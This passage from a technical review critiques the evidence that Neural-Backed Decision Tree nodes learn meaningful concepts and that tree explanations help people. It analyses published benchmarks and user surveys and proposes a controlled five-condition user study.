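Step 3 tests the node in isolation. A picture of an elephant can count as a success for a node deep in the animal branch even if the root would have sent it down the vehicle branch. A high score therefore doesn't mean the whole tree would have put the picture in the right group.

For the root of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR10, the accuracy on unseen animals and vehicles from CIFAR100 was between 80% and 95%. Wan and colleagues also tested four nodes of a ResNet18 NBDT on classes from TinyImageNet and compared them with the original network. The last column of this table is the number of CIFAR10 classes that belong to neither group:

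| Groups | TinyImageNet classes | Original ResNet18 | NBDT node | Difference in points | CIFAR10 classes in neither group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% | 8.71 | 0 |
| Placental or vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% | 9.39 | 4 |
| Carnivore or ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% | 16.41 | 6 |
| Motor vehicle or craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% | 8.45 | 6 |

The node for placentals and other vertebrates does only slightly better than chance, so its name has little support. Step 4 is to try another hypothesis in such a case, but Wan and colleagues set no threshold for a low score and report no second attempt. Anyone who tries several names should set aside some unseen classes for a final check, because the best of many guesses will score well partly by luck.

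A coin toss is also too low a standard if one group is much larger than the other. The 36 classes in the second test are all animals, so at least half of the 71 classes in the first test must be animals too, though the paper does not give the exact split. If four fifths were animals, a node that sent every picture to the animal side would score 80%, more than the NBDT's 74.79%. Measuring accuracy separately for each group and averaging the two would solve this problem.

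The last test is also very small. The percentages are consistent with 50 pictures per class, or 450 in total, in which case the NBDT node classified 38 more pictures correctly than the original network did. Pictures of the same class tend to go to the same side, so the number of classes matters more than the number of pictures. With nine classes, moving one class to the other side changes the accuracy by 11 points, which is more than the difference between the two models.

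It is also unclear whether all the classes were new. The paper describes them as unseen, but the caption of its results table uses the example of labelling a dog as an animal, and dog is one of CIFAR10's ten classes. Familiar classes would make the task easier for both models and weaken the claim that the nodes generalize.

### Why the comparison favours the node

The original network has no node for animals and vehicles, so Wan and colleagues check whether its most probable class belongs to the right group. The node has to choose one of two groups, but the network can choose any of ten classes, and a class in neither group counts as wrong.

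Suppose a picture of a bear is part of the test for carnivores and ungulates. The network gives frog 30%, cat 20%, dog 20%, horse 15%, deer 10% and the other classes 5% in total. Its answer is frog, which counts as a mistake, even though it gives the two carnivores 40% in total and the two ungulates only 25%. The node cannot make this mistake because frog is not among its options.

The handicap can be large. A node that guessed at random would be right half the time, but a network that guessed among all ten classes would be right only 20% of the time, because each group in this test contains two CIFAR10 classes. So the original network's accuracy of 45.50% in the test for placentals and vertebrates doesn't mean it did worse than chance at telling the two apart.

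A fairer baseline would add up the network's probabilities for each group and choose the group with the larger total. For the bear, carnivores would get 40% and ungulates 25%, so the network would be right. This baseline needs no training and chooses between the same two groups as the node.

The test for animals and vehicles avoids the main problem because every CIFAR10 class belongs to one of the two groups. But the most probable class can still be in the wrong group. For example, if a picture of a turtle gets 30% for ship, 25% for frog, 20% for bird, 15% for truck and 10% for dog, the most probable class is a vehicle, even though the animal classes total 55%.

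Two further baselines would help explain any remaining difference. The first would average the original network's logits at the same node, which would show how well the node works without the tree supervision loss. The second would sum the retrained network's flat softmax probabilities within each group, which would show whether the loss had made the network better at distinguishing the groups or had only improved the averages that the tree uses.

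The published figures support the claim that an NBDT node is better than the original network's most probable class at identifying which of two groups an unfamiliar picture belongs to. They do not show that the NBDT has learned the concepts better. The often-quoted gain of 16 points comes from the test for carnivores and ungulates, where six of the ten classes automatically count as wrong. The gain of 8.71 points for animals and vehicles is better evidence, but it too could shrink or disappear if the original network could use its total probability for each group.

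### Nodes that respond to the background

A node can score well on this test without having learned the concept in its name. Wan and colleagues passed pictures of seashores from TinyImageNet through a CIFAR10 tree, and 88% ended up in a group they describe as vehicles with a blue context. The tree classified most of them as ship, although the pictures contained no ships, so the node was apparently responding to the water.

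That group presumably consists of ship and plane, which would be called "craft" in WordNet. Most pictures of boats and aircraft fit both "craft" and "blue background", so the 77.78% for motor vehicles and craft does not show which name is right. A test that could tell would need pictures that fit only one of the names, such as boats in a yard, planes in a hangar and cars beside the sea. If the node grouped the boats in the yard with the motor vehicles, "blue background" would be the better name.

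The results for teddy bears are similarly ambiguous. The tree sent 90% of them to the animal side, and 30% ended at dog, more than at any other class. Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model generalizes to stuffed animals. But a teddy bear is not an animal, and the result would be equally consistent with a node that responds to fur. The four-step test would miss this because step 2 collects only pictures that fit the hypothesis. The test should also include toys, statues and empty landscapes, with a prediction for each under every rival name for the node.

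Even separating animals from vehicles may require little understanding of either. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) studies diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures in many small steps. On CIFAR10, the choice between a vehicle and an animal happens earlier than the choice between two animals, at about twice the noise level. A simple statistical model based only on each class's average picture and how its pixels vary together predicts these noise levels with a correlation of 0.89.

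These were image generators rather than classifiers, so the result doesn't show what an NBDT's root has learned. It does suggest another baseline, a linear classifier trained on the raw pixels of CIFAR10's animals and vehicles and tested on the same unseen classes. If that classifier also sorted three quarters of the pictures correctly, the root's score would not be evidence that it had learned a concept.

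### Looking at the most similar pictures

Wan and colleagues also searched ImageNet for the pictures whose features were most similar to a node's weight vector. They did this for the animal and motor vehicle nodes of two networks trained on CIFAR10, one with the tree supervision loss and one without. The results for the network trained with the loss included sea creatures and trains, which CIFAR10 does not contain. The results for the other network were mostly familiar things such as dogs, cars and boats. Wan and colleagues conclude that the NBDT captures the general concepts better.

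This check is quick and can reveal an obviously wrong name, but it covers only a handful of extreme cases. Pictures that barely reach the animal side would show much more about where the node's boundary lies. A wider range of classes among the best matches doesn't prove that the node has learned the right concept, because sea creatures would also match a node that responded to water.

There is also a mismatch between this search and the decision itself. The search looks at one node's vector, while the tree compares two. With the features x, the root chooses animal when

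⟨n_animal − n_vehicle, x⟩ > 0

A picture can be very similar to the animal vector and still go to the vehicle branch if it is even more similar to the vehicle vector. Ranking the pictures by the difference between these two similarities would match the node's decision rule. The most informative pictures to show would be those with the highest and lowest differences, a random sample of those near zero, and all the mistakes in a fixed set.

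### Background and chance in other trees

ProtoTree makes reliance on the background easier to see because its nodes compare a picture with a patch from a training image. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) shows a node that uses a green leaf to tell a gray catbird from a black tern. The leaf is part of the background, but it is a useful clue because terns in the training pictures usually appear against sky or water. On another path, a patch of sky helps to identify a white-breasted nuthatch.

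Nauta and colleagues point out that such a patch can reveal a bias the model has learned, rather than an error in the display. They suggest that a person could replace unwanted patches by hand. An NBDT doesn't show patches like these for its nodes, so someone has to suspect that the background affects a node before testing for it.

Even a visible patch can be ambiguous. In one example, a patch might match a tree swallow because of the bird's white chest or because of a curved branch. Patches near the root are often the hardest to interpret, probably because a single patch there has to divide many classes into two sets.

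There is also more than one way to choose the patch. Nauta and colleagues compared choosing each node's training image from all classes with choosing it only from classes the node can still lead to. The second method can look more sensible to a person, but the average accuracy was 82.2% with both. Two different pictures can therefore illustrate practically the same node, and a reader might name the node differently depending on which picture they see.

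A tree's starting point can also affect whether it has any meaningful groups to name. Li and colleagues warn that an early neural tree, which assigned classes to its leaves in rotation before training, may divide the inputs unreasonably because of this casual choice. An NBDT gets its groups from trained class weights, but its nodes could still respond to different things from one training run to the next. The four-step test should therefore cover several runs, each with its own tree.

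In *Adaptive Neural Trees*, Tanno and colleagues (2018) show a CIFAR10 tree that separated natural from man-made objects, and road vehicles from other vehicles, without any instruction to do so. They present it as a particularly interpretable example. They warn that the groups people find intuitive are not necessarily the best for the task, and that some datasets, such as handwritten digits, may have no underlying hierarchy.

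To check that the paths mattered, the researchers sent each picture to its least probable leaf. On CIFAR10, the error rates of three trees rose from 8–9% to between 74% and 98%, so the leaves had specialized in different pictures. The groups may still not have made sense to people, because leaves can also specialize in arbitrary sets of classes. The test would be pointless for an NBDT, since each leaf can give only one answer.

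Agreement with WordNet is limited evidence for a similar reason. Kang and Lin find it reassuring that the trees they built from networks' mistakes resemble WordNet's arrangement of the CIFAR10 classes. The resemblance shows that the networks confuse classes that people also consider related, but only a test on new pictures can show what the networks respond to in an image.

### Names and concepts from language models

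Language models can suggest names that WordNet lacks. In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) give GPT-4.1 the names of all the classes below each node and ask for short, mutually exclusive names for the groups. This should prevent overlapping names such as "placental" and "vertebrate". But the model still receives only the class names, so its names, like WordNet's, are hypotheses. Wang and Paschke recommend that a person review the trees in specialized fields.

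They also build readable concepts into the decisions. Each node has a short list of phrases, such as "fur texture" and "pointed ears", and uses CLIP to measure how well each phrase fits the picture. A small set of learned weights turns these scores into probabilities for the node's children. In principle, a person can then see why a picture went to the animal side, which they can't do with an NBDT because its features are unnamed.

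To find out whether the meaning of the phrases matters, Wang and Paschke replaced them with random words from a dictionary. These are the accuracies on CIFAR10 with 60 phrases:

| Model | Meaningful phrases | Random phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Flat model with all phrases in one layer | 90.93% | 89.20% |
| Tree with phrases divided among four nodes | 91.59% | 76.46% |

The flat model's accuracy hardly depends on what its phrases mean, because 60 random measurements already contain most of the information in CLIP's features. An explanation based on those phrases would therefore have little value. The tree's accuracy depends much more on what its phrases mean, but mainly because each node has so few of them. When every node had as many random phrases as the whole flat model, the tree became about as accurate as the flat model.

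The phrases can also be wrong about the picture. In one explanation for a belted kingfisher, the tree used the phrase "orange streaks", though the picture showed none. Wang and Paschke attribute this to CLIP, which matches text with the whole picture rather than a particular part of it. A node with a readable label can therefore have the same problem as one with a WordNet name.

Their comparison of trees shows why measuring accuracy cannot replace testing what the nodes mean. On CIFAR10, a random tree reached 90.82%, a tree built from class weights as in an NBDT 91.00%, and a tree built from CLIP's features 92.26%. On TinyImageNet, the figures were 60.35%, 70.84% and 71.24%. With ten classes, a random tree can be almost as accurate as one built from class weights, and a language model could probably find plausible names for many of the random tree's nodes.

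Yang and Wang, whose attribute trees also come from a language model, use pictures to decide which attributes to keep. An image search or image generator supplies 5 to 30 pictures of each attribute. They remove attributes that few training images match, prompt the language model for finer details of the most common ones, and repeat these steps five times.

The same approach could help test an NBDT's nodes. A language model could propose several names for a node, such as "craft" and "blue background", and the search could find pictures that fit some of the names but not others. Someone would still have to check the pictures, because a search for a dog's wet nose, for example, will mostly return whole faces, and a match may have nothing to do with the nose.

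## Testing whether the explanations help people

Accurate node names are of little use unless seeing the tree's path helps people make better decisions. Wan and colleagues tested this in three surveys, using CIFAR10 networks with a ResNet18 backbone. The first two surveys adapted measures from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' apartment-price experiments. No independent group appears to have repeated the surveys, but others have run similar tests on related kinds of explanation, mostly with discouraging results.

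### Finding the misclassified picture

In the first survey, respondents saw three pictures and had to say which one the model had misclassified. For the NBDT, they saw the decisions with their probabilities, such as "Animal (90%)" and then "Mammal (95%)", but not the last decision, which would have given away the predicted class. For the ordinary network, they saw saliency maps and class probabilities. Respondents found the mistake in 237 of 600 answers with the tree paths and 87 of 600 with the saliency maps, which Wan and colleagues describe as nearly three times better.

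Someone who picked one of the three pictures at random would be right a third of the time, or 200 times in 600. If the answers were independent, luck would usually give between 177 and 223 correct answers. The tree's 237 is therefore better than chance, but only by 37 answers. If each person answered many questions, the range would be wider and the result less certain. The paper does not give the number of people.

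The saliency result is harder to explain, because 87 is far below what guessing would produce. Perhaps respondents could also answer "not sure", although the paper doesn't mention that option. If 339 had done so and the other 261 had guessed, about 87 would have been right. In that case, saliency maps would have made people less willing to answer, and 200 would be the wrong baseline for the tree too. Without that option, something in the display must have made people less likely to choose the misclassified picture. Either way, the ratio of 237 to 87 is a poor measure of how much the tree helps.

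Hiding the last decision also made some mistakes impossible to spot. Wan and colleagues report that about 37% of the NBDT's errors happen at the final choice between two classes, so every decision shown in those cases was correct. If the survey pictures had the same share of such errors, and respondents guessed whenever they did not spot a mistake, a score of 39.5% would mean that they spotted only about 15% of the visible mistakes.

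The two displays also revealed different amounts about the network's prediction. A path that begins with "animal" is already a rough prediction, and anyone can see that it is wrong for a picture of a truck, whereas a saliency map doesn't include a class name. A fairer comparison would add up the ordinary network's probabilities for all animals and show the saliency-map group a rough prediction too, such as "animal, 90%".

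In normal use, people would also see the final prediction. If the picture is clear and the model labels a cat as "truck", they can notice the mistake without an explanation. The survey doesn't show whether the path helps people who already know the predicted class.

### Classifying blurred pictures with advice

The second survey reduced the resolution of CIFAR10's already tiny pictures by a factor of four to make the task harder. Without help, respondents classified 163 of 600 correctly, or 27.2%. Guessing among the ten classes would be right 10% of the time, though Wan and colleagues call the respondents' result not much more than guessing.

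Respondents then saw the ordinary network's prediction with a saliency map and the NBDT's prediction with its decisions, such as "Animal, Mammal, Cat". The two predictions always differed. Only the NBDT was right for 30% of the pictures, only the ordinary network for another 30%, and neither for the remaining 40%. With this advice, respondents gave 255 correct answers out of 600, or 42.5%. They chose the NBDT's prediction 312 times, the ordinary network's 167 times and some other class 119 times. These counts total 598, not 600.

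The improvement of 15 points shows that the advice helped, but not that the explanations did. The study had no condition in which respondents saw the two predictions without explanations. The predictions alone might have produced the same gain, because choosing between cat and truck for a blurred shape is much easier than choosing among ten classes.

Wan and colleagues interpret the results as improved trust, since 312 answers (52%) followed the NBDT although it was right only 30% of the time. But overreliance would produce the same gap. If each type of picture received a proportional share of the answers, the NBDT was right in 180 cases, so at least 132 of the 312 answers followed a wrong prediction. Both models were wrong in 240 cases, and at most 119 answers rejected both, so respondents accepted a wrong class in at least half of those cases.

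However, respondents did not follow the models blindly. Always following the same model would have given 180 correct answers, but respondents gave 255. If those who rejected both models were right 27% of the time, as in the unaided survey, about 223 of the correct answers came from following a model that was right, or 62% of the 360 cases where a model was right. Respondents may have been somewhat able to choose the right model, but they could have done so from the picture rather than the explanations.

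To separate trust from over-reliance, we need to know how often people followed each model when it was right and when it was wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) separately from under-reliance (rejecting good advice). It also cites earlier findings that people tend to believe plausible text explanations without checking them closely. The path "Animal, Mammal, Cat" may have had this effect, because it looks like a chain of reasoning but a reader could work out all of it from the word "cat".

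### Choosing which model to trust

In the third survey, Wan and colleagues asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which of two "experts" they trusted more. One expert's explanation was a saliency map and the other's was an NBDT path, and respondents could also answer "neither". The survey used only pictures for which the two models predicted the same class. Of the 374 respondents who chose an expert, 65.9% preferred the NBDT. For misclassified pictures, the figure was 73.5%.

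The majority is too large to be due to chance, so people did prefer the tree's explanations. But the higher figure for misclassified pictures is not a point in the tree's favor, because both models had made the same mistake and the best answer was "neither". The paper does not report how many people gave that answer, so we can't tell whether either explanation exposed the mistake.

A more favourable reading is that the path included an uncertain decision, and respondents valued a model that showed when it was uncertain. Testing this would require comparing paths that had an uncertain step with paths that showed high confidence at every step. The reported result fits a persuasive explanation as well as an informative one.

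### Believing explanations of wrong predictions

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant independent tests, 19 studies with 50 participants each. Several tested ProtoTree, the tree with image patches at its nodes. The studies also covered Grad-CAM, the saliency method from the NBDT surveys; BagNet, which adds up evidence from small regions; and ProtoPNet, which compares patches without a tree. All four methods explained bird species classifications, and the researchers hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

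In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was right. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, later asked a similar question about their own method, which adds patch explanations to an existing network. They had 60 participants per dataset. These are the results for birds:

| Explanation | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference in points |
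|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| EPIC | 61.1% | 70.6% | −9.5 |

The difference shows whether people can tell right predictions from wrong ones, whereas someone who believed every prediction would score 100% in the first column. ProtoTree's explanations barely helped people tell them apart. With EPIC, people believed wrong predictions more often than correct ones, but on ImageNet pictures they believed correct predictions more often, by 8.4 points.

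Kim and colleagues considered this task a measure of confirmation bias, so their main test showed participants four predictions at once and asked which was correct. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, participants chose the correct class 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. So the saliency method that did so badly in the NBDT survey can be quite informative in a different task, but it gave people almost no help when the model was wrong.

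Kim and colleagues changed this test for ProtoTree because the full tree, with 511 decision nodes and paths of up to ten steps, overwhelmed people in pilot studies. They showed participants the path up to the last two decisions and let them make those two themselves by judging whether each patch was present in the picture. Participants reached the correct class 33.8% of the time, and chance was again 25%.

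Another version asked participants to pick the first step in the path that they disagreed with, which is close to what an NBDT is supposed to make possible. Judged by these answers, participants were right about the prediction 52.8% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. They understood decision trees, scoring 86.5% on questions about a simple example. The trouble was with the individual steps, because there was almost no correlation (0.06) between how similar two patches looked to people and how similar they were according to the model.

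An NBDT might do better because its steps have names, and checking "animal" against a picture is easier than comparing two patches of feathers. CIFAR10's classes are also far more familiar than bird species, but people need an explanation less when they know the classes. The bird results suggest that explanations may not help as much on harder problems, where people would need them. Kim and colleagues had no bird experts among their participants, and they say that an ideal test would involve the people who would actually use the system.

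*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, hides the similarity values the model uses, and splits the patches by class in a way the model does not. These criticisms of the similarity ratings and the patch display are fair, but they matter less for the finding that people believed wrong predictions nearly as often as correct ones, because people only had to judge whether each prediction was right or wrong.

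### Preference without better performance

*HiBRIDGE* (Nigro, Gunes and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on robots, comes closer to testing the value of a hierarchy itself. The researchers built two models that choose what a robot should say in a group conversation and whom it should address. One chooses in steps, such as whether to start a topic or respond to one, and the other chooses among all the options at once. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each model's predictions and turned each tree's paths into explanations.

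Twenty people each compared the two models' explanations for four video clips. They preferred the stepwise model's explanation 45 times and the flat model's 23 times, and the other 12 answers were "both" or "neither". In a separate task, similar to the first NBDT survey, they predicted the robot's next move from an explanation that hid the final decision. Despite their preference for the stepwise explanations, neither kind of explanation made their predictions measurably more accurate than having no explanation. Each person saw only two clips with each kind, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

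Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar split in a much larger sample. Participants could predict a model's output better when the model was transparent and had few inputs, but they were no better at following its predictions when doing so was beneficial.

Many studies of visual explanations still measure only what people like. Yang and Wang asked 37 people to choose among four explanations for each of 15 pictures, and participants chose Yang and Wang's method 57.66% of the time. *PiPS* (2026) asked participants to rate the quality of its explanations and received 26 valid responses. *ProtoSSL* (2026) compared explanations only where both models had predicted correctly, which kept accuracy from affecting the ratings but gave participants no model errors to detect. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) concludes from its own user study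 that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough.

Evidence is scarce even in medicine, where Wan and colleagues hoped NBDTs would be useful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of models that explain medical images by comparison with typical examples, found only two studies that tested the explanations with people. One had two participants. In the other, ten clinicians estimated fetal age from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with its explanation as well.

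### A user test for an NBDT

The NBDT surveys mainly lack a set of conditions that differ in only one respect, which the following five would supply. All five use the same network, trained with the tree supervision loss, and only pictures for which its tree and its flat softmax predict the same class.

| Condition | What people see with the picture | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing | How well people do alone |
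| Prediction only | The class and its probability | Whether advice helps |
| Flat path | The same, plus the groups above the class, with probabilities added up from the flat softmax | Whether naming the groups helps |
| NBDT path | The class and the tree's own decision probabilities | Whether the tree head adds anything |
| Borrowed path | The same class, with decision probabilities from another picture | Whether people use the probabilities or only like seeing a path |

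The last condition is a placebo, in which people see a borrowed path instead of the real one. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used a placebo of saliency maps that contained no information about the model, and found that people predicted the model's decisions less accurately with them than with no explanation. *ProDG* (2026) compared real explanations with ones built from randomly chosen classes. If people did as well with the borrowed path as with the real one, the tree's probabilities would not be helping them.

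The test itself could run as follows:

1. Choose pictures whose true class is known but which participants find hard, such as blurred objects or similar species. Make the model right on half of them, so that accepting every prediction gives a score of 50%.
2. Assign each person at random to one condition. Begin with a practice round and a short quiz, and repeat a picture later to catch people who aren't paying attention, as *VisionLogic* (2025) does. Replace names such as "chordate", which appears in the NBDT's own sample output, with words that participants know.
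3. Ask for the person's own answer, then show the advice and ask for a final answer.
4. Compare the accuracy of the final answers across conditions. Report separately how often people accepted wrong predictions and how often they rejected correct ones.
5. Compare the final answers with the model's accuracy alone. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) notes that people with AI advice often do better than people alone but still fail to beat the AI.

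Suppose people see 100 correct and 100 wrong predictions. When they see only the prediction, they accept 80 correct and 60 wrong ones, so they judge 120 of the 200 correctly. When they also see the NBDT path, they accept 90 correct and 75 wrong ones, so they judge 115 correctly. Researchers who surveyed only trust would conclude that the path helped, because acceptance rose from 140 to 165, even though people became worse at telling when the model was wrong.

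Random assignment needs many participants, which is hard to arrange with specialists. In the ultrasound study described in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, each clinician instead went through all the stages, with at least 24 hours between them. This needs fewer people, but the explanation always comes last, so practice could account for part of any improvement. Changing the order for half of the participants would help, at least for the two stages with advice.

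The cost of testing ordinary participants is manageable. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% takes about 1,500 answers per condition if the answers are independent. If each person gives 20 answers, and answers from the same person are slightly correlated (0.05), the requirement roughly doubles to about 2,900 answers per condition. That takes about 147 people per condition, or 735 across five conditions. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, a ten-minute test would cost just under $1,500 before the recruitment website's fees.
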